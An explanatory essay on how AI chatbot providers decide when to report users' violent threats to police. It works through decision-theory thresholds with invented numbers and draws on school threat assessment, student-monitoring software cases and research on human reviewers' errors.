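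Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so it wouldn't cover a page kept in a locked drawer. It might cover a message to Claude because Anthropic's staff can read it, which means the company's practice of human review could help establish an element of the crime. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires prosecutors in a threat case to show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the words threatening. A woman who believed that only a machine would read her words could reasonably argue that she didn't consciously disregard that risk.

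Marceno said in a statement that users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous." More of them understand that since her arrest. Some will stop confiding plans to chatbots and others will stop confiding in them at all. A provider can't tell which users it has silenced.

### When the company itself is the target

The man in San Francisco, who had named Anthropic's chief executive, said he had been joking, which may be true. If so, being reported to the police was a severe consequence for a joke, but much worse can follow a message about a rifle and a named person.

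This case is weak evidence of how readily Anthropic reports threats against strangers. Anyone who receives a threat may report it to the police, and an employer has a duty to protect its staff. A café owner who found a note threatening the manager would go to the police without first asking whether the danger was imminent and credible.

The company also has more information and more ways to respond when it is the target. Its staff know that the threatened employee exists, where he works and whether he has had trouble with this user before. They can warn him within minutes and post a guard at the door, so a delay of nearly four days is less dangerous for him than it would be for Martin's supervisor, who would have no guard.

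There is still a conflict of interest, because the people who set the threshold for reporting work with or for the person in danger. They might report someone who threatens a colleague on evidence they would dismiss if the target were a stranger. They may also want to report someone whose threat they doubt, for example to have a police record in case the person turns up at the office. That is reasonable for an ordinary victim, but harder to defend for a company that can search its critics' private conversations, because some critics will say violent things about its executives without meaning them.

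The long delay in San Francisco counts against the idea that Anthropic was quick to call the police on its own behalf, though one case can't settle the question. It would be cleaner for reviewers to judge the conversation with the target's name and employer hidden, and to apply the same threshold they would use for anyone else. In the meantime, the security team could protect the executive without anyone reporting the user to the police.

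## The arithmetic of a low detection threshold and a high reporting threshold

OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed over whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. People can disagree like this because they read the messages differently or because they differ on how bad a needless police visit would be. A short formula from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps separate these two causes.

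### When a response is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a user is really planning violence. Let B be the good a response does if he is, and C the harm it does if he isn't. Responding then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The provider should respond when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the provider should act when

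p > C / (B + C)

The values of B and C here are invented, in units where one needless warning does 1 unit of harm. If warning a real plotter does 99 units of good, the threshold for a warning is 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. If a needless referral does 100 units of harm and a correct one does 300 units of good, the threshold for a referral is 100/(300 + 100), or 25%. So if reviewers put the chance that Martin is serious at 5%, the provider should warn him but not report him.

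Doctors make the same trade-off. They may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a threshold implies. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 5% implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same reasoning, a provider that reported only when it was at least 90% sure would imply that a needless police visit is nine times worse than losing the chance to stop a real plot, a ratio few people would defend if the plot were a shooting.

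A mild response justifies a low threshold only if it also does some good. The figure of 99 units for a warning is generous, because there is little evidence that warnings change the minds of people who have picked a target and a date. If a warning did only 9 units of good, its threshold would be 10%.

B is also smaller than the harm of an attack, since some plotters never act and the police can't stop all the others. If an attack does 1,000 units of harm, half of plotters would carry one out, and a referral stops 60% of those attacks, then B is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 300.

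Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that doctors sometimes define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot, and then count the risk of that event in both the probability and the benefit. A reviewer could make the same mistake with Martin. If she estimates the chance that he will attack, rather than the chance that he is planning to, her estimate already accounts for plotters who never act. B should then be 600 and the threshold about 14%. If she kept the threshold at 25%, she would fail to report some people she should.

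### When a closer look is worth having

So far the provider has had to decide on the evidence it already has, but it can usually look more closely first, as a doctor can by ordering a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that determine when a test is worth running. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the higher one. A test makes sense only between them, because only there can the result change what the doctor does.

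*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009), a set of teaching notes for medical students, sets out the algebra for the probabilities at which to test and to treat. For a suspected plot, human review is the test and referral is the treatment. Let s be the share of real plotters that reviewers pass on for referral, f the share of harmless users they pass on by mistake, and T the burden of a review, including staff time and the intrusion on the user.

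Compared with doing nothing, a review has an expected gain of p × s × B, an expected harm of (1 − p) × f × C, and a cost of T. It breaks even when

p = (f × C + T) / (s × B + f × C)

At higher probabilities, the risk is that the review wrongly clears a real plotter. Reporting at once becomes better than reviewing when p exceeds

((1 − f) × C − T) / ((1 − s) × B + (1 − f) × C)

Suppose reviewers pass on 80% of plotters and 0.1% of harmless users, and ignore the cost of review for now. With the values of B and C used for referral, review is worthwhile when the probability that the user is a plotter is between about 0.04% and 62%. A provider could therefore send Martin's conversation to a reviewer on very weak evidence and still require a probability of 25% before calling the police.

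Medicine has examples of such a gap. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which clinicians in South Africa considered invented patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable patient in hospital, the clinicians' choices implied that they wanted the probability of tuberculosis to be about 80% before treating. Given the accuracy of the available test, testing was worthwhile once that probability reached about 8%.

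The gap exists only because the test adds information. If reviewers ignored the conversation and passed on one case in ten at random, s and f would be equal. With free reviews, both limits would then equal C/(B + C), the same 25% as before, leaving no range in which review helps. The provider would have to either flag only people it was already prepared to report or report people on the basis of the flag alone.

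The upper limit matters when a company adds more stages of review. Suppose one reviewer estimates a 70% chance that Martin is a real plotter and sends the case to a second reviewer, who wrongly clears a fifth of real plotters. On these figures, the second review does more harm than good, even if it takes no time. An in-depth investigation should either be more accurate than that or concentrate on cases that are still in doubt.

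Both formulas treat a review as pass or fail, but a good reviewer can say how worried she is. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a graded result as a yes or no understates the range in which testing is worthwhile. The best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A provider that keeps the reviewer's estimate can therefore require a clearer finding after a weak flag than after a strong one.

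### A hundred plotters among 100 million users

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack in a given year. Its classifier flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. Even this low false-positive rate, applied to nearly 100 million people, produces about 100,000 false flags, compared with 90 true ones. Roughly one flagged user in 1,100 is a plotter.

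Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. They report 80% of the plotters, which is 72 people, and 0.1% of the harmless users, which is 100 people. Of the 172 people reported, 72 are plotters, so the precision of the reports is 42%. The probability that a user is a plotter was 0.09% among those flagged, and is well above the 25% threshold among those reported.

It can do so because reviewers are 800 times as likely to pass on a plotter as a harmless user (80% divided by 0.1%). Raising the probability that a user is a plotter from 0.09% to 25% requires a ratio of at least 370. If reviewers catch 80% of plotters, they must pass on no more than about one harmless user in 460.

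At ten minutes a case, the reviews take about 16,700 hours, or the working year of about ten people, which a company with 100 million users can afford. The harm to users from the intrusion is harder to measure, but the example gives a break-even point. The 72 correct referrals do 21,600 units of good and the 100 false ones do 10,000 units of harm, leaving a gain of 11,600 units, or about 0.12 for each of the 100,000 reviews. That is about an eighth of the harm done by a needless warning. If having a stranger read a private conversation harms a user more than that, the scheme does more harm than good. Most of these users will never know that anyone read their chats, so the true harm may be lower, but people who object to the scanning on principle would put it much higher.

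The scheme also misses 28 plotters. Ten never reach a reviewer and reviewers clear the other 18, so better reviewers could catch at most those 18.

The 42% is an average over all the referrals, but the 25% threshold applies to each one. A provider could average 42% by combining some near-certain cases with many 5% cases that it shouldn't have reported, so someone has to check the weakest referrals separately.

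### Small changes that ruin the result

| Version of the example | Plotters reported | Harmless users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Reviewers pass on 2% of false flags | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Staff read a random fifth of the flags | 14 | 20 | 42% |
| Reviewers pass on a random tenth of cases | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

If a reviewer wrongly passes on 2% of harmless users, the provider reports 2,000 harmless people along with the 72 plotters, or about 28 for each plotter. The referrals still do 21,600 units of good, but they now do 200,000 units of harm. The 0.1% error rate in the example is an assumption, and it would take evidence to establish how close real reviewers come to it.

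When staff can read only a fifth of the flags and pick them at random, they see 18 of the 90 flagged plotters and report about 14. The share of referrals that are correct stays at 42%, because false referrals fall in the same proportion. An outsider who saw only that figure would think the system was working as well as before, although it now catches 14% of plotters instead of 72%. An outsider would learn even less from a bare total like OpenAI's count of referrals, since a low number could result from careful reviewing or a long queue.

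Ranking the flags recovers some of the loss. If the fifth of flags that the classifier ranked highest contained 60 of the 90 plotters, staff who read only those would report 48 people instead of 14. Reading only the top flags has the same effect as raising the detection threshold until the software flags only as many people as staff can read. A provider that lowers its detection threshold without hiring anyone therefore only lengthens the queue. If it doesn't rank the flags, the extra false ones also make staff less likely to reach a real plotter in time.

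### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

The reviewers in the example refer 0.1% of the harmless users the software flagged. The software flagged these users because their messages resemble a plot, so a reviewer who would suspect one in a thousand ordinary users will suspect a much larger share of them.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 false flags come from people whose messages are as alarming as a plotter's. They might be furious people who will never act, or writers whose narrators sound real. If reviewers can't tell them from plotters, they pass on 80% of this group, the same share as for plotters, or 1,600 people. The reviewers clear the other 98,000 users as accurately as before, wrongly passing on about 100, so precision is about 4%.

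For the same reason, a second reader of the same messages may add very little. If two reviewers each wrongly flag one harmless user in a thousand, they will both wrongly flag one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated. But if Martin's remark about the last shift misleads one reader, it will probably mislead the next.

The software and the reviewer can also miss the same plot. A plotter who asks dull, practical questions may get a low score from the software, and a reviewer who happens to see those questions may find nothing wrong.

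Reviewers add most when they have information that the software didn't. In Martin's case this could be the complaint letter, a draft of the story he says he is writing, or an earlier account under another name. If the software has already scored all of that, the reviewer can add only a better understanding of it. She is also less likely to correct the software if she assumes it is usually right. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to make sure reviewers understand the limits of any automated system. In the invented example, that would mean telling them that only one flag in 1,100 is real.

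### What people found when they checked flagged images

No provider has published real figures for violent plots that could replace the invented ones. OpenAI published some for child sexual abuse images in November 2026, when it released a new classifier that other organizations can use. In a test on user-uploaded images, it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI added that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from finding roughly the same number of abusive images with about half as many flags.

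A similar improvement in the invented example would reduce the reviewers' work from 16,700 hours to about 8,700. It might also cut false referrals from 100 to 52 and raise precision to 58%. But if the new software removed only cases that reviewers would have cleared anyway, they would still report the same 100 harmless people. This would save the provider staff time and spare nearly 50,000 users an unnecessary review, but the referrals would be no more reliable.

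fal, which hosts image-generating models and tried the classifier early, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. invideo AI, a video software company that also tried it early, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The ban rate doesn't measure how many flags were correct, because staff may have dealt with some cases without a ban. Reviewers at fal left more than a quarter of the high-confidence flags unconfirmed, and identifying new abuse material is much easier than judging whether someone is planning a murder.

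Images are easier because a trained reviewer can usually settle the question by looking at the picture, though a person's age can be hard to judge. OpenAI could also train and test its classifier on material from past cases with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse. With Martin, the reviewer has to predict what he will do on Monday, and his messages may fit an attack and a bad week equally well. The provider also has very few real plots to learn from and often can't tell afterwards which of its reports were right, so it can't easily correct its software or its reviewers.

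A high score in testing can also mislead. OpenAI released the classifier with a model card, a document that describes how the classifier was built and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic. The main reason is usually a difference in how common the harmful material is. In a test with equal numbers of plotters and harmless users, 99.9% of the invented plot classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 0.09% among the provider's actual users.

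An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the image classifier caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 85% to 90% for the other racial groups in the test. They note that researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation software too. A violence classifier might misread slang that is common in one community and send far more of that community's harmless members to reviewers, who may misread the slang in the same way. A provider that measured only its overall precision wouldn't notice the disparity.

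### When the possible harm is enormous

Suppose reviewers suspect a user of planning an attack so large that preventing it would do 99,900 units of good instead of 300. A needless referral still does 100 units of harm. The reporting threshold falls to 100/(99,900 + 100), or 0.1%, so the provider should report the user even if up to 999 of every 1,000 such users are harmless.

If all 100 plotters in the example were planning something on that scale, most of the earlier conclusions would change. The reviewers who referred 2,000 harmless people would be doing far more good than harm. The average flagged user, with a 0.09% chance of being a real plotter, would almost justify a referral before anyone had read the conversation. Above about 0.5%, the provider should call the police without waiting for a review, because the 20% chance that a reviewer wrongly clears a real plotter would be too dangerous.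 If reviews were free, they would be worth doing at any probability above about one in 800,000. A randomly chosen user has a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter, just below that limit, so staff would have reason to read the chats of anyone who seemed even slightly more suspicious than average.

Most people would reject that result, partly for numerical reasons. B should be an average over everything a user might plausibly be planning, weighted by likelihood. It shouldn't be set by a massacre just because nearly any angry user could conceivably be planning one. If one real plotter in 100 intends an attack worth 99,900 units to prevent and the others intend attacks worth 300, the average is about 1,300 and the threshold is about 7%. That is much lower than 25% but still far above 0.1%.

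B and C also change as the number of reports grows, which the formula doesn't account for. If a provider sent the police 100,000 reports, officers would reach the real plotters late or not at all, which lowers B, and might arrive at harmless people's homes knowing less about them, which raises C. No one could reliably apply a threshold of 0.1% either. A reviewer may be able to tell a 5% case from a 50% one, but could hardly tell a 0.05% case from a 0.2% one.

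Other reasons for rejecting the result concern fairness, and would remain even with better estimates. Doctors seem to resist very low thresholds too. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis was around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that they consider causing a death by needless treatment worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would call this an error.

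Providers have a better case for such reluctance than doctors do. A patient who takes an unnecessary drug bears the harm, but would also have received the benefit if the disease had been real. If the police visit Martin by mistake, he bears the harm of a precaution taken to protect his supervisor. B and C are totals that treat harms to different people as though one person bore them all, so the formula doesn't show whether it is fair to frighten 999 people to stop one. Someone who thinks it is unfair may still accept it when the alternative is hundreds of deaths.

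The police can make the choice less stark by changing how they respond to a report. If officers first checked gun records and earlier complaints without contacting Martin, a needless report might do 10 units of harm instead of 100. With B still at 300, the threshold would fall to about 3%. B might also fall, because a records check on its own would prevent less harm than a visit. But the check is another test in Pauker and Kassirer's terms, and it uses information that neither the software nor the reviewer has.

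Two reviewers could read everything Martin wrote, agree that there is a 2% chance he is planning an attack, and still disagree about calling the police because one is thinking of a single victim and the other of a crowded warehouse. Rereading the conversation might help them agree on how many people he could hurt, but it won't settle how many harmless people the company should be willing to report to prevent one such attack. If the company hasn't decided that in advance, the answer will depend on which reviewer is on duty.

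## How well human reviewers judge threats

The example with 100 million users depended on reviewers who recognize 80% of plotters and wrongly refer only one harmless user in a thousand. No provider has published error rates for its reviewers. The most encouraging evidence comes from American schools, where teams have judged threats for more than twenty years, but those teams have much more information than a provider's staff do.

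### Threat assessment in schools

Threat assessment is a structured method for judging whether a person who alarms others is moving towards violence. The U.S. Secret Service's *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (2018) is a guide for schools setting up a team of teachers, counselors, administrators and, if possible, a police officer. The Secret Service recommends a "relatively low" threshold for the team to step in. Falling grades or sudden withdrawal can be enough, because it is easier to help a student through a breakup than to deal with him once his classmates are afraid.

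The school sets a separate threshold for involving the police. CNA (2025), an American research organization, notes that this assumes the school leads the process. Most cases don't need an officer. In 2016–17, the most common reports to Colorado's tip line for students were about suicide, bullying, drugs, self-harm and depression.

The Secret Service wants schools to tell local police immediately about any threat of violence or behavior involving weapons. Its guidance sets a higher threshold for involving the police than for looking into a student's behavior, but this mostly keeps officers out of cases about depressed or bullied students. The guidance therefore supports a provider looking into weak signs early, but not withholding a threat from the police until the evidence is strong.

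Once a case is open, the team interviews the student, his parents, classmates and teachers. It also reads his social media, finds out whether his family keeps guns, and may search his locker. Classmates are especially worth asking because in 81% of the school attacks in earlier Secret Service research, someone else knew what the attacker was thinking or planning.

### Transient and substantive threats

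Schools need a way to sort threats because students make so many of them. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* cites a survey of 9,487 students in which more than half of secondary school boys and about 40% of the girls said they had threatened someone with violence in the past year.

In 2001, Dewey Cornell, a professor at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed a widely used method for sorting student threats into transient and substantive ones. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) describes its history. A transient threat is a joke or an expression of anger or frustration from a student who has no lasting intention to hurt anyone. For example, a boy shouts "I'll kill you" during a basketball game and apologizes an hour later. A substantive threat reflects a lasting intention to hurt someone. Signs include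 a specific plan, a weapon, an attempt to recruit helpers, or repetition over several days. If the school's team can't decide which kind a threat is, it treats the threat as substantive.

An explanation or apology usually settles a transient threat. When a threat is substantive, the team acts to protect the intended victim. If the substantive threat was to kill or seriously injure someone, the student also gets a mental health evaluation, the police investigate, and the school writes a safety plan.

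Martin's week would probably count as substantive, because he brings up the supervisor again on Saturday and asks about a way in. A provider's reviewer can see that persistence in the text. But Cornell's teams also learn from how a student reacts when an adult asks what he meant. The reviewer can't question Martin, and has only whatever he told the model when it asked.

### What the school studies measured

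In the first field test, teams in 35 schools handled 188 threats and resolved about 70% of them as transient. A later University of Virginia study of the state's public schools also found that teams judged the vast majority of threats not to be serious.

Cornell and two colleagues then ran a randomized trial in 40 schools, half of which used the guidelines, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in the comparison schools were almost three times as likely to be suspended for more than ten days, according to the University of Virginia. Students in the schools that used the guidelines were more likely to get counseling and a meeting with their parents.

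*A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools* (Cornell, Sheras and colleagues) compared 280 Virginia high schools, of which 95 used the guidelines, 131 had their own procedures and 54 had no threat assessment. Schools using the guidelines averaged 10 long suspensions, compared with 15 in the other two groups. The researchers controlled for school size, poverty and neighborhood crime, but they did not assign schools to the groups, so the difference may arise because well-run schools were quicker to adopt the guidelines.

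The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, reports that in a more recent project in schools that followed the guidelines, only 5% of threats led to criminal charges and 1% to an arrest.

These results show that trained teams can handle most threats without severe punishment. Attacks are too rare for studies of this size to show whether the teams prevent them. A team that kept overlooking dangerous students would also have a low arrest rate. Cornell and Maeng (2020) disclose in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* that much of the research comes from the method's inventor.

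Investigators can misjudge a threat even after talking to the people involved. The Secret Service describes a young man who wrote online that he wanted a cheap assault rifle for a mass shooting. Federal investigators met him in March 2016, and a relative told them that he was troubled and liked to make outlandish statements. In December 2017 he shot and killed two students at his former high school. The relative's explanation would have been correct for most people who write such things.

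### What the reviewer has instead

Some police forces have units that assess threats full time. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for setting them up, lists situations that may justify opening a case. In one, a woman turns up at her former workplace soon after losing her job and says her old boss will "get what he deserves", which is very nearly what Martin said on Tuesday.

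The unit would begin with a preliminary inquiry. An officer might interview Martin or someone who knows him well, check his criminal record and look at his public posts. The unit would then either close the case and record why, or move to a full assessment with several interviews, wider records checks and perhaps a search.

| What they can do | School team | Police unit | Provider's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
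| Interview the person | Yes | Yes, if he agrees | No |
| Ask people who know him | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find out about weapons | By asking his family, or searching his locker | Through records, consent or a warrant | Only if he mentions them |
| Read what he typed in private | Rarely | With consent or legal authority | Yes, if the provider still has it |
| Follow the case for months | Yes | Yes | Only while he keeps using the service |

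The reviewer has one advantage over the others, which is being able to read what Martin typed on Saturday night. He may never have told anyone else, and a school or police team that started with an interview might never hear about it. The conversation and the interview are most useful together, which is a good reason to make referrals before the reviewer feels sure.

How early to report depends on who receives the report. A unit like this can begin with a quiet records check instead of sending a patrol car, and the Secret Service tells these units to put prevention ahead of prosecution. But many places have no such unit, and even the one in Los Angeles had only five detectives and a supervisor when the guide came out. A provider would have to know whom to call in each town.

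### Software that scans pupils' accounts

School monitoring more closely resembles what a provider does, because software finds the messages and sends them to people. Thousands of American school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) investigated the results for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

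Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle has long advertised that its own staff check flagged material before alerting a school, so a human reviewer had probably seen many of these false alarms and passed them on.

The other third weren't all planned attacks, because Gaggle also looks for self-harm and nudity. Officials credit it with detecting "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If those came from the same ten months, they were a few percent of the alerts. Nobody counted the dangerous messages that Gaggle missed, so the records don't show what share it caught.

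The system produced only about four alerts a day across the whole district, but soon after the launch the superintendent told the school board that staff were unprepared and overwhelmed, and blamed insufficient training, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Each alert may take a phone call, a meeting and a conversation with a frightened parent, so the earlier estimate of ten minutes a case may be far too low for all but the obvious mistakes.

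In one Lawrence photography class, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged pupils' pictures as nudity and deleted them from the school accounts. Pupils who had kept copies could show that the flags were wrong, and the district later adjusted the software. A user locked out of a chatbot account may have no copy of the conversation to show that the flag was a mistake.

### When a school alert ends in an arrest

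In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday while chatting on her school account with friends who had been teasing her about her tan. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

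Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school immediately. Someone who read the whole exchange could have recognized the joke and still had a strong reason to report it, because the law set such a low threshold for reporting.

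A Florida case is closer to a provider's referral, because Snapchat itself alerted the FBI. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. The company's software detected the comment, and police arrested her at school within hours. It's unclear from her lawyer's account to Lurye whether anyone at Snapchat read the comment before the company contacted the FBI.

An alert can hurt a child even when it doesn't lead to an arrest. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health evaluation, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have badly needed help. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very large number of children remember the experience as traumatic.

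### Looking for something that is almost never there

Reviewers also have to stay alert through long runs of harmless cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

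Some of those misses were slips by volunteers who had got used to pressing "no" and sometimes noticed the tool a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the task but let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses went away. A provider could apply the same simple fix by letting reviewers reopen a case they have just dismissed.

Experts doing slow, serious work miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into the ordinary workload of a breast screening service, where very few patients have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

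In the earlier example, only one flagged user in 1,100 was a plotter, a much lower rate than Wolfe's volunteers faced. If rarity doubled the reviewers' misses from 20% to 40%, they would report 54 plotters instead of 72. Later experiments suggest that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to answer "yes", rather than worse at seeing the difference. More reluctant reviewers would also report fewer harmless people, so their precision could rise even as they missed more plotters.

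The percentages themselves don't apply to reviewing threats. A reviewer reads sentences instead of scanning a picture, and a message naming a supervisor and a day is hard to overlook. Many users in the queue have also broken some rule, so reviewers don't answer "no" to every case.

### Trusting the software too much

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of them a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

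Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI ratings, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80% of the time when the rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

In both experiments, people had reason to think the computer was usually right. Reviewers won't have that sort of trust in flags that are wrong 1,099 times out of 1,100, and after enough false alarms they will probably start dismissing flags too quickly. They seem more likely to defer when the software has ranked a case as low priority, or when a case reaches the second stage with a note from a worried colleague.

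None of these experiments on rare targets or automation tested people reviewing threats. A provider could run such an experiment with its own staff and old conversations, and would learn more from it than from more research on mammograms.

### What is known about OpenAI's reviewers

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who worked there, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. The Florida woman described her chats with Claude in similar terms.

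If the team is as far behind as the article suggests, hiring more readers would do more good than refining the criteria they apply.

OpenAI also came to this work fairly late. When some ChatGPT users began losing touch with reality, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. An investigator who is good at exposing networks of fake accounts won't necessarily know how to judge a case like Martin's.

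On 2 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms over the company's failures to report violence. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) describes this as internal dissent. Employees disagreed over users' privacy and when to make a referral, much as staff had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Better training wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it is partly about values.

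OpenAI had written in its April statement, a few days earlier, that it was strengthening its detection, review processes and escalation criteria, and concentrating on hard cases, such as those where it isn't clear whether a request is legitimate. It promised to prioritize safety "while balancing privacy and other civil liberties". That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaint that there are too few people to read the flags.

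One lawsuit describes a possible mistake by reviewers who did read the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges OpenAI flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. She alleges that a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored his access, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

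If that is accurate, the human reviewers undid a correct decision. Doe also says that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him. Her notice offered information from someone who knew the user, which reviewers usually lack. A provider that gets a report like hers should have the reviewers reread the account alongside it, even if they cleared the user a week before.

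### Why the reporting threshold moves

Reviewers apply a threshold set by their employer, which has an interest in avoiding blame. After an attack, reporters and lawyers can find the one conversation that the company should have reported. Needless referrals rarely make the news, because people who were questioned and cleared by the police usually want to forget about it. This imbalance pushes companies to lower the threshold for reporting, and OpenAI did loosen its criteria around the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

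Privacy complaints weigh against human review. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) used leaked documents to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Those readers weren't looking for threats, but users who are angry that strangers read their chats may not care about the reason. In Lawrence, students sued the school district over what they called "drag-net searches and seizures", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

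Cost mostly affects the detection threshold, because reviewing fewer flags takes fewer people. It can also raise the reporting threshold, because staff need time to prepare a referral and the police may follow up with questions or a court order.

The invented values from the earlier arithmetic show how far the company's interests can move the threshold when nothing about Martin has changed. A correct referral did 300 units of good and a needless one did 100 units of harm, so the threshold was 25%. If executives add 600 units of good for the lawsuits and headlines that a correct referral would spare the company, the threshold falls to 10%. If they instead add 200 units to the harm of a needless referral because they fear a privacy scandal, it rises to 50%.

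The two pressures won't reliably balance, because they come at different times. A company may report too little for years, then report too much for the six months after a shooting. Individual reviewers also feel pressure to pass doubtful cases to the next stage, because doing so protects them. But if everyone does this, the in-depth investigators get a queue as long as the first one.

### Written criteria and second readers

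Written criteria can help keep the threshold steady because people are more likely to notice when it changes. The Secret Service tells police units to use standard forms so that investigators collect the same information each time, but to leave room for other questions. On a form for Martin's case, a reviewer might have to record whether he has named a real person, whether there is a date, and what he has done to prepare. A reviewer who had to record all three would be less likely to end the review just because Martin says he is writing a story.

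Criteria can't make up for missing information, though. Fazel and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of structured tools for predicting violence and other offending, covering almost 25,000 people, about a quarter of whom went on to offend. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by the tools for violence, 41% later committed a violent offense. The assessors generally had case files or interviews, and violence was far more common among the people they assessed than among chatbot users. A reviewer with a similar checklist but only a transcript shouldn't expect to do as well.

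A second reviewer can reread the cases that the first wants to refer, so that police visit fewer harmless people, or reread the dismissals, so that the company catches more plotters. In the earlier example there are 172 referrals and nearly 100,000 dismissals, so companies will be tempted to check only the referrals. A sensible compromise is to have the second reviewer reread the dismissals that the first marked as uncertain, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons.

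Outside experts will similarly miss mistakes if they see only the difficult cases that OpenAI's staff bring them, because they never see a case that a reviewer wrongly thought was easy. Giving a psychologist some ordinary dismissed cases to review every month would help. Psychologists usually work by talking to people, so they are also well placed to point out what a transcript can't show. North Carolina's state police unit had two psychologists and a social worker on its staff when the Secret Service wrote its guide.

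### Audits, planted cases and feedback

An auditor who samples dismissed cases at random is unlikely to find a missed plotter. In the example, reviewers wrongly cleared 18 plotters among roughly 100,000 dismissals. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-six chance of including any of them, and the auditor might not recognize one who was included. Sampling is still useful because it can show how often two careful people disagree, whether reviewers opened the earlier chats, and whether reviewers clear some groups of users less readily than others.

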